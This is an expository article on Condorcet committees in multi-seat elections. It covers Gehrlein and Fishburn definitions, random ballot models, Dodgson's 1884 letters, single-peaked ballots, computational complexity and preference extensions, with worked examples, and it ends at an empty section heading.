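# Condorcet committees of a given size: what they are, when they exist and how often they occur

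## Ranked ballots, head-to-head majorities and the Condorcet winner

A Condorcet committee is a group of candidates that wins an election for several seats by majority vote, roughly as one candidate can win an election for a single seat. The idea belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The committee is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who analysed majority voting in the 1780s. Voters fill several seats at once when they choose a city council, a board of directors or a shortlist of job applicants. Theorists disagree about how to extend the single-seat idea to such elections.

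On a ranked ballot, a voter puts the candidates in order from best to worst. The string abcd stands for a ballot with a first, b second, c third and d last. With m candidates there are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 complete rankings, which is 6 for three candidates and 24 for four. The profile is the full list of the n voters' ballots.

The profile determines the result of every two-candidate contest, even though nobody voted on any pair. Candidate a beats candidate b if more voters rank a above b than b above a, wherever they rank the other candidates. With m candidates, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs to check.

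Kamwa and Merlin (2018), in *Coincidence of Condorcet Committees*, give an example in which three voters rank four candidates, with ballots abcd, dabc and cabd. Each cell below shows which candidate in the pair that voter prefers.

| Pair | abcd voter | dabc voter | cabd voter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | a | a | a beats b, 3–0 |
| a against c | a | a | c | a beats c, 2–1 |
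| a against d | a | d | a | a beats d, 2–1 |
| b against c | b | b | c | b beats c, 2–1 |
| b against d | b | d | b | b beats d, 2–1 |
| c against d | c | d | c | c beats d, 2–1 |

The six results put the candidates in a single order, a, b, c, d. A majority graph shows such results as arrows, each pointing from the winner to the loser. If the four candidates are placed in a row in that order, every arrow points to the right.

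Candidate a beats everyone else and is the Condorcet winner, and d loses to everyone else and is the Condorcet loser. You can't tell this from first places, since a, c and d have one each, and b has none but beats both c and d.

In larger elections the gap between first places and head-to-head results can be much wider. McLean (2019), in *Voting*, reproduces an 1873 example by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll). Of eleven electors, three rank the candidates acdb, four bacd, three cadb and one dacb. Candidate b has the most first places, four, and would win under the usual British and American rule. But the other seven electors put b last, so b loses to each rival by 7 to 4, and that rule elects the Condorcet loser. Candidate a, first on only three ballots, beats b by 7 to 4, c by 8 to 3 and d by 10 to 1.

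Dodgson had recommended the Borda count, in which each candidate gets points according to his place on each ballot. His college, Christ Church, soon used it to fill a post. Becker came out ahead of Baynes by 48 points to 47, but Baynes beat Becker head to head, and the college elected Baynes. According to McLean, by 1874 Dodgson had moved to comparing the candidates in pairs, and used points only when the comparisons produced no clear winner.

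### When the majorities run in a circle

Such cases exist with as few as three voters. If the ballots are abc, bca and cab, two of the three voters put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. The arrows of the majority graph run round a triangle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whoever takes the seat, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate. Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Dodgson, who had not read him, rediscovered it and in 1876 called it a cycle, the name still used. In one of his examples, with eleven electors and four candidates, a beats d, d beats c and c beats b, each by 6 to 5, and b beats a by 7 to 4.

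A cycle can occur below a Condorcet winner. If a fourth candidate d is ranked first on each of the three ballots, d is the Condorcet winner, while a, b and c still beat one another in a cycle. The cycle doesn't affect who wins a single seat, but if there are two seats to fill, no candidate has a clear claim to the one left after d.

### Two ways of drawing ballots at random

How often cycles occur depends on the ballots people cast, which theorists often model as random. Most of this work uses one of two models. Under impartial culture (IC), each voter independently draws one of the m! rankings with equal probability. Under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), every possible set of counts of how many voters cast each ranking is equally likely.

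IC and IAC give different probabilities even with three candidates and three voters. Under IC there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely ways for the voters to draw their ballots. In one of these, all three draw abc. In six, they draw one each of abc, bca and cab, because any voter may hold any of the three ballots. Under IAC there are 56 equally likely lists of totals, and each of these two outcomes corresponds to one list, so they have the same probability. All three voters agree on a ranking with probability 1/36 under IC and 3/28, nearly four times as much, under IAC. A cycle arises when the ballots are abc, bca and cab or their mirror images cba, acb and bac. Its probability is 12/216, about 5.6%, under IC and 2/56, about 3.6%, under IAC.

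With many voters, IAC and IC can give very different probabilities. For three candidates and a very large electorate, the probability that one candidate has more than half of the first places is about 9/16 under IAC and about zero under IC (McCune, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote*). Under IC, each voter's ranking is like an independent roll of a fair die, so in a large electorate each candidate ends up with very nearly a third of the first places.

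In a very large electorate, IAC amounts to cutting a stick at five random points and using the lengths of the six pieces as the vote shares of the six rankings. If the pieces for abc and acb, the two rankings with a on top, are placed at the left end, they make up more than half the stick exactly when at most one of the five cuts falls in the left half. Each cut is equally likely to fall in either half, so there are 32 equally likely patterns, and 1 + 5 = 6 of them have at most one cut on the left. Candidate a therefore has a majority of first places with probability 6/32, or 3/16. The same is true of b and c, and two candidates cannot both have a majority, so the probability that one of the three does is 3 × 3/16 = 9/16.

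The choice of model makes little difference for some questions. For example, McCune and colleagues simulated elections with 1,001 voters to see how often two multi-seat voting methods agree, and found broadly similar percentages under impartial culture (IC) and impartial anonymous culture (IAC).

### Ballots that stop early

Both models assume that every voter ranks every candidate. Real voters often rank only one, two or three, and whoever counts the pairs must decide how to treat these truncated ballots. Election offices treat all the candidates a voter leaves off as tied for last place, which McCune and colleagues call the weak order model. A ranked candidate therefore gains a vote against every unranked one. If both candidates in a pair are unranked, the ballot counts for neither.

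When some voters leave candidates off their ballots, one candidate can beat another without the support of half the voters. McCune and colleagues give an invented profile of 10,000 ballots, many of them truncated, in which C beats A because 4,000 voters rank C above A and 3,700 rank A above C. The other 2,300 list only B and D.

The convention of ranking unlisted candidates last can also decide who wins a pair. In the same profile, D beats A by 5,399 to 4,601. If the office counted only ballots that list both A and D, A would beat D by 2,802 to 2,498, and D would become the Condorcet loser, since D loses to B and C on either count. The convention makes sense for a voter who names her favourites and dislikes the rest about equally, but less sense for one who has never heard of the rest.

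### From one seat to several

Suppose now that the three voters with ballots abcd, dabc and cabd have two seats to fill, so k = 2. Their ballots don't determine whether the pair {a, b} would beat {c, d} in a majority vote, even though a and b each beat both c and d head-to-head, because the voters ranked candidates and not pairs. The abcd voter clearly prefers {a, b}. The other two voters decide the result, but each has their first and last choices in {c, d} and their second and third in {a, b}, so their ballots don't show which pair they prefer.

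Kamwa and Merlin distinguish the candidate approach, in which voters rank candidates, from the committee approach, in which they rank whole committees of the required size. The candidate approach is more common in the literature and in practice, and one good reason is that each voter usually has fewer options to rank. A voter can rank four candidates in 24 orders, but those candidates form six possible pairs, which can be ranked in 720 orders. Ten candidates form 120 possible committees of three. The argument for the committee approach is that voters are electing a committee and may care about its mix. For example, someone who likes two candidates for the same reason may not want both.

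This difference was already part of a quarrel in the London press in 1884. The Proportional Representation Society, led by Sir John Lubbock, held its first formal meeting that March. It is now the Electoral Reform Society, and its own account of its origins, *140 years of winning electoral reform*, lists Dodgson among the early members. The Society wanted what is now called the single transferable vote, in which each voter has one vote and ranks the candidates. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and any votes beyond the quota pass to the next name on the list.

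In May and June Dodgson attacked the rule for passing on these surplus votes in four letters to the *St James's Gazette*, which his collected works print as Carroll's *Proportionate Representation* (1884). His first example is a town with two seats and 11,999 voters, where 4,000 votes secure a seat. 5,000 voters list A then B, 3,000 list A then C, 1,400 list B first and 2,599 list C first. A wins a seat with 4,000 votes to spare. If the ballots to transfer are drawn at random from A's, the most likely split is 2,500 to B and 1,500 to C. C then takes the other seat with 4,099 votes to B's 3,900, although 6,400 voters prefer B to C and only 5,599 prefer C to B.

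Both counts are correct, but they include different voters. Dodgson lets all 11,999 voters judge between B and C. The Society's method leaves that choice to the 7,999 whose votes did not go towards electing A, on the grounds that the other 4,000 already have a representative. People who want the two seats to represent as many voters as possible will prefer the Society's method, while those who think the whole town should approve of both members will prefer Dodgson's.

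Arthur Cohen, one of Dodgson's opponents, defended the election of A and C as the fair way to give effect to the voters' wishes, and a Mr Sidgwick added that the method gave the minority its share. Dodgson replied that he had nothing against proportional shares for parties. But in this town A was certain of a seat, only two results were possible, and 6,400 voters wanted A and B while 5,599 wanted A and C. "No compromise is possible", he wrote, and the majority should have its way. His complaint had shifted from candidates to pairs, though he did not say so. The shift makes no difference here, because choosing two of three candidates is the same as choosing which one to leave out. With four candidates, majority comparisons of pairs can disagree with majority comparisons of candidates, as the ballots abcd, dabc and cabd show.

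Kamwa and Merlin, following a 2004 study by Danilo Coelho, trace both modern approaches to this debate. One looks for a committee that no rival committee would defeat, and the other for members whom no outsider would defeat. This may give Dodgson a little too much credit, because his last letter fits neither approach. In the letter's example, 39,999 electors fill three seats, and 10,000 votes secure a seat. Of these electors, 21,840 rank A, B, D in that order, 10,160 rank A, C, B, and 7,999 vote for Z, the only Conservative. The Society's method would most probably elect A, B and Z, but Dodgson had no doubt that justice required A, B and C.

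If candidates missing from a ballot are counted as tied for last, however, D beats C by 21,840 to 10,160. D also beats Z, and A, B and D each beat every candidate outside that group of three. Later that year, in *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884), Dodgson explained that he preferred C because more than two full quotas of voters put A and B first, and more than one further quota put A and C first. This is an argument about proportional shares. He proposed letting candidates pass on their surplus votes as they saw fit.

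Later theorists dropped the quotas and extended the head-to-head majority to k seats in three ways, all of which reduce to the Condorcet winner when k = 1 and every ballot is complete. A Gehrlein committee is a set of k candidates in which every member beats every candidate outside the set. A Fishburn committee is a set of k candidates that a majority of voters prefers to any other set of k candidates. A Condorcet winning set is a set of candidates such that no outsider is ranked above all its members on half or more of the ballots.

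## Committees in which every member beats every outsider

Nearly all published counts of Condorcet committees use the definition from William Gehrlein's *The Condorcet criterion and committee selection* (1985), under which a set S of candidates is a Condorcet committee if every candidate in S beats every candidate outside it. If S has k of the m candidates, with 1 ≤ k < m, its members must win k(m − k) contests, one for each pairing of a member with an outsider. Contests between two members or between two outsiders don't affect whether S qualifies.

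The ballots abcd, dabc and cabd produce a Gehrlein committee of every size, because the majority preferences rank the candidates in the order a, b, c, d. The committee is {a} for one seat, {a, b} for two and {a, b, c} for three.

Candidate b belongs to the committee {a, b} even though all three voters prefer a to b, because that defeat doesn't matter when a is also a member. Aziz, Elkind and colleagues (2017) note in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* that each member of such a committee would be the Condorcet winner if the other members left the election. They think the definition suits shortlists and prizes, where the people chosen don't have to work together.

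Gehrlein committees can also be defined by votes on substitutions. Suppose that anyone may propose to replace one member with one outsider, and that each voter decides by comparing those two candidates. Sekar, Sikdar and Xia prove in *Condorcet Consistent Bundling with Social Choice* that the committees that survive every such proposal are exactly the Gehrlein committees. Their setting is a seller who puts together a bundle, such as a package of television channels. The result covers only substitutions of one candidate at a time, not votes between whole committees.

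The idea appeared before Gehrlein's paper, in *A note on condorcet sets* (Good, 1971), which is about political platforms instead of candidates and credits the definition to C. J. Goetz, who had suggested it informally to a colleague. Good didn't fix the size of the set. He noticed that if P beats Q and R, and Q beats R, then both {P} and {P, Q} qualify. To get a single set, he reserved the name "Condorcet set" for the smallest set whose members all beat every outsider. That set always exists, though it may contain every candidate. Gehrlein set the size to the number of seats, so {P} is the committee for one seat and {P, Q} is the committee for two, but for some numbers of seats such a committee may not exist.

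The names for these committees vary and can mislead. Gehrlein called them Condorcet sets, Kamwa and Merlin write "Condorcet Committee à la Gehrlein", and Aziz and colleagues use "strongly Gehrlein-stable", though they changed "strongly" to "strictly" in the conference version of *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*. Either adverb distinguishes these committees from a weak version, in which no member loses to an outsider but members may tie with outsiders. The two versions are the same when no contest ends in a tie, which is always the case when an odd number of voters rank every candidate.

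### One committee at most for each size

Suppose S and T are Gehrlein committees in the same election, and neither contains the other. Then some candidate x is in S but not in T, and some candidate y is in T but not in S. Because S is a Gehrlein committee, x beats y, and because T is one, y beats x. These can't both be true, so one of the two committees must contain the other.

Two Gehrlein committees of the same size must be identical, so an election has at most one for each size k. If their sizes differ, the larger committee contains the smaller. For example, if a town enlarges its council from two seats to three and has a Gehrlein committee for both sizes, it keeps its two councillors and adds a third.

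A Condorcet winner belongs to every Gehrlein committee, because anyone outside the committee loses to all its members and a Condorcet winner loses to nobody. A Condorcet loser belongs to none, because every member must beat at least one outsider and a Condorcet loser beats nobody. An election with a Condorcet winner may have no Gehrlein committee of two, and an election without one may still have a Gehrlein committee of three.

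Nesting also repairs a slip in Good's proof that his smallest set always exists. He removes candidates one at a time, assuming that as long as a smaller qualifying set remains, some candidate beats nobody who is left. This assumption fails in one of his own examples, where three candidates in a cycle each beat three others, who form a second cycle, so all six beat somebody. The theorem is still true. The full list of candidates qualifies because it has no outsiders, so at least one qualifying set exists, and since qualifying sets lie inside one another, exactly one of them is smallest.

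### Blocks in the majority graph

The majority graph shows which committee sizes are possible. Assume for now that there are no ties, so exactly one arrow joins each pair of candidates. Two candidates belong to the same block if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other candidates. A candidate with no such two-way connection forms a block alone. Graph theorists call these blocks strongly connected components. No block has exactly two members, because the single arrow between two candidates runs only one way. Each block is therefore either one candidate or a group of at least three connected by cycles.

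Suppose a member x of one block beats a member y of another, while some member y′ of the second block beats a member x′ of the first. Then a path runs from x to y, through the second block to y′, on to x′, and through the first block back to x. All four would belong to one block, which contradicts the assumption that there were two. So all the arrows between two blocks point the same way. By the same reasoning, three or more blocks can't beat one another in a circle, so the blocks form a line in which each beats every block below it.

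A Gehrlein committee of size k exists exactly when the top block, or the top several together, contain k candidates, and those candidates are then the only such committee. Suppose a committee included x but not y, and a path of arrows led from y to x. The path starts outside the committee and ends inside it, so at some step an outsider beats a member. A Gehrlein committee must therefore contain every candidate with a path to one of its members. It can't split a block, or skip a block and include a lower one. Aziz and colleagues use this argument to prove that the committee is unique and that a computer can find it quickly.

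With the ballots abcd, bcad and cabd, the candidates a, b and c beat one another in a cycle, and all three voters put d last. The first block is {a, b, c} and the second is {d}, so the only possible cut comes after three candidates. Every member of {a, b, c} therefore beats the one outsider, but no committee of one or two has this property. If the town elects a and b, c beats a. If it elects b and c, a beats b, and if it elects a and c, b beats c.

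With the ballots dabc, dbca and dcab, d is the Condorcet winner and a, b and c form the same cycle below it. The blocks are {d} followed by {a, b, c}, so the only committee is {d}.

With four candidates and no ties, the line of blocks has only four patterns: four single candidates, one candidate above a cycle of three, a cycle of three above one candidate, or a single block of four. Only the first can be cut in the middle, so a Gehrlein committee for two seats out of four exists only if there is no cycle. The condition is looser with five candidates, because a committee of two can exist despite a cycle among the bottom three, and a committee of three can exist despite a cycle among the top three.

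If more than half the voters place the same k candidates in their top k positions, in any order, each of those k beats every outsider, however the other voters vote. For example, if more than half the voters support one party and rank its candidates above everyone else's in the same order, the first k candidates in that order are the Gehrlein committee. *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (Scriven and Kohli, 2026) therefore places the definition at the majoritarian end of a scale that runs to proportional representation.

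### Counting wins

We can test for a Gehrlein committee without drawing the graph by counting how many rivals each candidate beats. If no contest is tied, the k candidates with the most wins form a Gehrlein committee exactly when their wins add up to k(k − 1)/2 + k(m − k).

The k members of a committee play k(k − 1)/2 contests among themselves, and each contest gives one of them a win, so this part of their total is the same for every set of k candidates. They can have at most k(m − k) wins over outsiders, and they reach that maximum only if every member beats every outsider. The total therefore reaches k(k − 1)/2 + k(m − k) only for a Gehrlein committee. It is enough to check the k candidates with the most wins, because no other set of k candidates can have a larger total. Sekar and colleagues use the same split to find the bundle of k items that wins the most contests against items left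 out.

For m = 4 the sum has to be 3 for one seat, 1 + 4 = 5 for two seats and 3 + 3 = 6 for three.

| Ballots | Wins | One seat (3 needed) | Two seats (5 needed) | Three seats (6 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd, dabc, cabd | a 3, b 2, c 1, d 0 | 3: {a} | 5: {a, b} | 6: {a, b, c} |
| abcd, bcad, cabd | a 2, b 2, c 2, d 0 | 2: none | 4: none | 6: {a, b, c} |
| dabc, dbca, dcab | d 3, a 1, b 1, c 1 | 3: {d} | 4: none | 5: none |

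The shortfall is the smallest number of contests that a committee of that size can lose against outsiders. It is 1 in every failed case in the table, so each of those elections would have a Condorcet committee if the result of one particular contest were reversed.

The same test works in larger elections. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (Calver, Pallan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 145 voters and five candidates, in which 50 voters rank the candidates ABCDE, 40 BECDA, 20 CBDEA, 30 DBECA and 5 EDBCA. B beats everyone and A loses to everyone, while C beats D, D beats E and E beats C. B therefore has 4 wins, C, D and E have 2 each, and A has none. For one, two, three and four seats, the highest total wins are 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the totals needed are 4, 7, 9 and 10. So {B} and {B, C, D, E} are Gehrlein committees, and there is none for two or three seats. A has the most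 first places, 50, but is left out even with four seats because the other 95 voters all rank A last.

Even if every committee member has more pairwise wins than every outsider, a member may still have lost to an outsider. For example, six candidates can have 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. For the top three to beat all the others, they would need 12 wins in total, 3 from the contests among themselves and 9 against the others. They have only 11, so one of them lost to an outsider.

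### Ballots on a left–right line

On some kinds of ballots, cycles can't occur and a committee of every size is certain to exist. The best known are single-peaked ballots, which the economist Duncan Black introduced in 1948. All voters accept the same left-to-right order of the candidates. Each voter has a favourite and, of two candidates on the same side of that favourite, prefers the nearer one. Voters can disagree about whether a candidate on the left is better than one on the right. If four candidates stand in the order A, B, C, D, a voter whose favourite is D must vote DCBA, while one whose favourite is B can vote BACD, BCAD or BCDA. For a given order, only 8 of the 24 rankings of four candidates are single-peaked, and 16 of the 120 rankings of five.

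Suppose the number of voters n is odd. Order the voters from left to right by the position of their favourites, and let c be the middle voter's favourite. Take any candidate x to the left of c. The middle voter and everyone after him have favourites at c or further right, so c is either their favourite or lies between x and their favourite. These (n + 1)/2 voters, a majority, all rank c above x. By symmetry, a majority also ranks c above any candidate to the right of c, so c is the Condorcet winner.

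If c is removed from every ballot, the ballots are still single-peaked, and the new middle voter's favourite beats every other remaining candidate. Repeating this ranks all the candidates so that each one beats everyone ranked below. Every block is therefore a single candidate, and the top k candidates are the Gehrlein committee for k seats.

Calver and colleagues illustrate the procedure with 211 voters and four candidates. A has 50 first places, B has 51, C has 90 and D has 20, so the middle voter, the 106th in the line, prefers C. After C is removed, the middle voter's favourite is B, and after B is also removed, it is A. The order is C, B, A, D, and the committees are {C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}.

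Calver and colleagues also show that the members of such a committee always stand next to one another on the line. Suppose an outsider x stood between two members s and t. A majority would prefer s to x, and a majority would prefer t to x. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter would rank x below both s and t. This is impossible on a single-peaked ballot, because x is either the voter's favourite or lies between the favourite and at least one of s and t.

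A Gehrlein committee therefore can't balance left against right by leaving out the middle. In another example from Calver and colleagues, 61 voters choose two of five candidates, ordered A to E from left to right. Twenty voters rank them BACDE, ten CBADE, eleven CDEBA and twenty DECBA. If each voter voted for their top two, B and D would win with 30 and 31 votes. But C beats each of them by 41 to 20, and D beats B by 31 to 30. The Gehrlein committee is therefore {C, D}, and the voters on the left get no member of their own.

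An election is single-crossing if the voters can be lined up so that, for each pair of candidates, everyone who prefers one is on one side and everyone who prefers the other is on the other side. If the number of voters is odd, the side that includes the middle voter is always a majority. The middle voter's ranking is therefore the majority order, and the committee for k seats is that voter's top k. Aziz and colleagues give an example with fifteen voters and eleven candidates, a to k. The eighth voter's first four choices are f, d, e and c, so the committee for four seats is {c, d, e, f}, although none of the other fourteen voters ranks f first.

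These patterns are sufficient for committees of every size, but not necessary. The ballots abcd, dabc and cabd aren't single-peaked on any line. A candidate whom some voter ranks last must be at an end of the line, so c and d would be the two ends. The dabc voter would need a next to d, and the cabd voter would need a next to c, which is impossible because b is also between c and d. The majorities still form a single order, which is all that committees of every size require.

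### What ties change

Ties can occur when the number of voters is even, or when some voters leave candidates off their ballots. Under Gehrlein's definition, a committee fails if any member only ties with an outsider. The proofs of uniqueness and nesting still hold, since they use only the fact that members beat outsiders. The block argument also holds if each tie is treated as two arrows, one in each direction. Ties then tend to merge blocks, which removes possible committees.

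The win count needs a small change, because a tie between two members gives neither of them a win. If a committee exists, each member has at least m − k wins and each outsider has at most m − k − 1, so the k candidates with the most wins are still the only possible committee. The last step is to check that they win all k(m − k) of their contests with outsiders.

The weak version lets members tie with outsiders, so more than one committee of the same size can qualify. *On Stable Rules for Selecting Committees* (Kamwa, 2017) gives an example with six voters: three vote adbc and one each votes bcda, cabd and bacd. Candidate a beats everyone, b beats c by 5 to 1, and d ties with both b and c at 3 to 3. For two seats, both {a, b} and {a, d} are weak committees, and for three seats both {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are. Only {a} is a Gehrlein committee in the strict sense.

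By the reasoning in the earlier proof, if S and T are two weak committees of the same size, every candidate who is only in S ties with every candidate who is only in T. If x is only in S and y is only in T, then y can't beat x because S is a weak committee, and x can't beat y because T is one. Kamwa notes that a Condorcet winner still belongs to every weak committee.

The weak committees for two and three seats can have no members in common. Take the six ballots abcde, abdec, abecd, cdeab, decab and ecdab. Half the voters rank a and b above c, d and e, and the other half do the opposite, so every contest between the two groups is a 3 to 3 tie. Everyone prefers a to b, while c beats d, d beats e and e beats c, each by 4 to 2. A weak committee can't include only some of c, d and e, because one of those left out would beat one of those included. The only weak committee for two seats is therefore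 {a, b}, and the only one for three seats is {c, d, e}.

Salvador Barberà and Danny Coelho published a profile with this feature in 2008. They concluded that a rule that always elects a weak committee when one exists may be a poor way to draw up shortlists. Aziz and colleagues reply that the objection applies only to weak committees, since strict committees always nest.

Scriven and Kohli cover both versions with one rule, which excludes a set if at least a share p of the voters prefers some outsider to some member. When p is one half, a tie between an outsider and a member excludes the set, as in Gehrlein's definition. When p is just above one half, the outsider has to win, as in the weak version. A lower p makes it harder for a set to qualify. When p is one quarter, more than three quarters of the voters have to prefer each member to each outsider.

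Suppose an arrow runs from x to y whenever at least the share p of voters prefers x to y. Candidates that can reach each other by following arrows form a block. A set qualifies if no arrow enters it from outside, which means it consists of whole blocks. When p is one half or less, at least one arrow joins every pair, because at least half the voters must prefer one of the two candidates. The blocks then form a single line, so at most one set of each size qualifies. When p is above one half, some pairs may have no arrow between them, and several sets of the same size can qualify. In Scriven and Kohli's example, three voters rank seven candidates 1234567, 3456127 and 5612347, and p is four fifths, so an arrow requires all three votes. The pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} all qualify.

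### How hard the committee is to find

A computer can quickly find the strict committee or establish that there is none. It compares each pair of candidates, sorts them by number of wins and checks whether the top ones form the committee. Aziz and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election. The result holds with or without ties. It also covers the weak version when there are no ties, because the two versions are then the same.

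With ties, the weak version becomes a packing problem. To fill k seats, we must pick blocks whose sizes add up to exactly k, and we can pick a block only if we also pick every block that beats it. In the six-ballot election above, the blocks for the weak version are {a}, {b} and {c, d, e}, and b can have a seat only if a does. Picking the blocks is easy when there are three, but with hundreds of blocks of different sizes, the number of combinations is enormous.

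Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a weak committee of size k exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed committee is quick, but a fast method that always decided correctly whether one exists would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of exactly filling a knapsack when some items may go in only if certain others do.

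The reduction turns each item into a cycle of candidates, with one candidate per unit of size. Each required item's candidates beat the candidates of the items that depend on it, and all other contests are ties. The number of seats is the knapsack's capacity, so a weak committee exists exactly when the knapsack can be filled. Two candidates can't form a cycle, so if any item has size two, all the sizes and the capacity are first multiplied by three. Ballots that produce these contests always exist, because two voters can be added for each pair in which x must beat y. One ranks x, y and then the others, and the second ranks the others in reverse order and then x and y. The two voters cancel out on every pair except x and y.

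In theory, the problem remains hard even for small committees. Trying every set of k candidates always works, but the number of sets grows roughly like m to the power k. Gupta, Jain and colleagues prove in *Gehrlein Stability in Committee Selection* that the weak problem is W[1]-hard in the size of the committee, which is strong evidence that no method can keep k out of the exponent of m.

These results matter little for most elections of people, because there are few enough sets to check them all and a large electorate rarely splits exactly in half on many pairs. Hardness is more of a concern when a few judges rank a great many options. Aziz and colleagues mention a search engine that ranks possible answers to a query by several criteria, each acting as a voter. With four or six criteria, there may be many ties among thousands of answers. Using an odd number of criteria removes the ties,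 so the hard version of the problem doesn't arise.

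## Committees that beat every rival committee in a vote

The voting theorist Peter Fishburn proposed in 1981 that voters should judge a committee as a whole. Under his definition, a set S of k candidates is a Condorcet committee if, for every other set of k candidates, a majority of voters prefers S. Different voters can make up the majority in each comparison. An election has at most one such committee of each size, because two of them would have to beat each other.

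Aziz and colleagues consider this definition natural for small working groups, whose members have to work closely together. Studies that Kamwa and Merlin cite recommend it for a body that should reflect the electorate accurately.

The practical obstacle is that voters would have to rank many committees. With nine candidates and four seats, there are 126 possible committees, and a full count would compare 7,875 pairs. Elections rarely collect such ballots, so researchers usually start from rankings of candidates and infer how each voter would probably rank the committees. A rule for doing this is called a preference extension.

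### From ranking candidates to ranking committees

Kamwa and Merlin study two ways to extend a voter's ranking of candidates to committees. A leximax voter prefers the committee whose best member she ranks higher. If both committees have the same best member, she compares their second-best members, and so on. A leximin voter prefers the committee whose worst member she ranks higher. If the worst members are the same, she compares the next worst, and so on.

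A leximax voter with the ballot abcd ranks the six pairs in the order {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d}, {c, d}. A leximin voter with the same ballot puts {b, c} above {a, d} but otherwise agrees. The two rules agree on 14 of the 15 comparisons between pairs because those 14 follow from assuming only that a voter is always worse off when a committee swaps one member for somebody she ranks lower. For example, she must prefer {a, b} to {c, d}, since replacing a with c and then b with d makes things worse twice. The assumption doesn't settle {a, d} against {b, c}, because replacing a with b is a loss and replacing d with c is a gain.

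If a voter gives each candidate points and compares committees by their totals, she prefers {a, d} to {b, c} when the gap between her first and second choices is larger than the gap between her third and fourth. Scores of 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the leximax ranking, and scores of 7, 6, 4 and 0 reproduce the leximin ranking. With Borda scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gaps are equal, so she is indifferent.

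Voters who leave candidates off their ballots need a slightly different rule. *Computing and Testing Pareto Optimal Committees* (2018) defines versions of both extensions for ballots with ties. In the version that resembles leximax, the voter prefers the committee with more members from her top group of tied candidates. If the committees have equally many, she compares her second group, and so on. In the version that resembles leximin, she prefers the committee with fewer members from her bottom group, and if those numbers are equal, she compares the next group up. If she only divides the candidates into those she likes and those she doesn't, she prefers the committee with more members she likes under both versions.

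### How a committee can lose when all its members win

The ballots abcd, dabc and cabd show how much the extension can matter. Their Gehrlein committee for two seats is {a, b}, but the result of a vote between {a, b} and {c, d} depends on how the voters extend their rankings:

| Extension | abcd voter | dabc voter | cabd voter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximax | {a, b} | {c, d} | {c, d} | {c, d} wins 2–1 |
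| Leximin | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} wins 3–0 |
| Sum of Borda scores | {a, b} | indifferent | indifferent | {a, b} wins 1–0 |

The dabc and cabd ballots don't show which of the two committees those voters prefer. If both voters care most about getting their favourite, they outvote the abcd voter.

Under leximax the committees then form a cycle in which {a, b} beats {a, c}, which beats {a, d}, which beats {b, c}, which beats {b, d}, which beats {c, d}, which beats {a, b}, each by 2 to 1. Every committee loses to another one, so there is no Fishburn committee, even though the majorities between candidates contain no cycle. Under leximin, {a, b} beats all five rivals, so it is the Fishburn committee.

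Leximin can produce the same conflict. With the ballots abcd, acdb and bcda, the Gehrlein committee for two seats is again {a, b}. But the acdb voter ranks b last and the bcda voter ranks a last. Under leximin, voters care most about avoiding their last choice, so both prefer {c, d}, which wins by 2 to 1. Under leximax, all three voters prefer {a, b}. These ballots are the earlier three reversed, with the candidates renamed, which is why leximin and leximax swap roles.

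### Replacing one member at a time

Kamwa and Merlin prove that if all voters use leximax, or all use leximin, every Fishburn committee is also a Gehrlein committee. Suppose a committee C has a member b who doesn't beat some outsider x, and let D be the same committee with x in place of b. Under either extension, a voter prefers C to D exactly when she ranks b above x, because the other members are the same. The vote between C and D therefore has the same result as the vote between b and x. Since b doesn't beat x, C doesn't beat D, so C isn't a Fishburn committee.

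Since the argument treats each voter separately, it also covers electorates in which some voters use leximax and others leximin. Kamwa and Merlin conclude that where there is no Gehrlein committee, there is no Fishburn committee either. The number of Gehrlein committees in real ballots is therefore an upper limit on the number of Fishburn committees, as long as voters extend their rankings in one of these ways.

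The converse fails because a Gehrlein committee is sure to beat only the rivals that differ from it in one member. With nine candidates and four seats, there are 20 such rivals. The other 105 differ in two or more members, and the contests between candidates don't decide those votes. If there is only one seat, or if only one candidate misses out, every rival differs in one member and the two definitions coincide. With four candidates and two seats, the only uncertain vote is between the Gehrlein committee and the two candidates left out.

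Sekar and colleagues prefer to compare a bundle only with bundles that differ from it by one item, because they doubt that real people compare it with every other bundle of the same size. But a company selling television packages can ignore those wider comparisons more easily than a town electing a council can. If most voters would rather replace two councillors at once, they may not care that each councillor would beat any single challenger.

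### Separable preferences

The proof works for many other extensions. A voter's preferences over committees are separable if her choice between two candidates never depends on who fills the other places. For example, if she prefers {a, c} to {b, c}, she must also prefer {a, d} to {b, d}. Kamwa and Merlin show that when preferences are separable, a Fishburn committee is always the Gehrlein committee of the rankings that these preferences imply.

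This result works in the opposite direction from an extension, deriving voters' rankings of candidates from their rankings of committees. Kamwa and Merlin take this approach from Jean-Pierre Benoît and Lewis Kornhauser, who studied voting for assemblies in the 1990s. The derivation isn't always possible. In one of Kamwa and Merlin's examples, a voter ranks the pairs {a, c}, {c, d}, {a, b}, {b, c}, {b, d}, {a, d}. She prefers a to b if c has the other seat, but b to a if d has it. No ranking of the candidates can describe her preferences, so she can't fully express them on an ordinary ballot.

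Separability is a demanding assumption, as Benoît and Kornhauser admitted, because it rules out voters who care about a committee's mix. With four candidates and two seats, if voters are never indifferent, each ballot allows only two rankings of the committees, leximax and leximin. With more candidates, many other rankings are possible, and the theorem covers them all.

### Does some extension work, or does every extension work?

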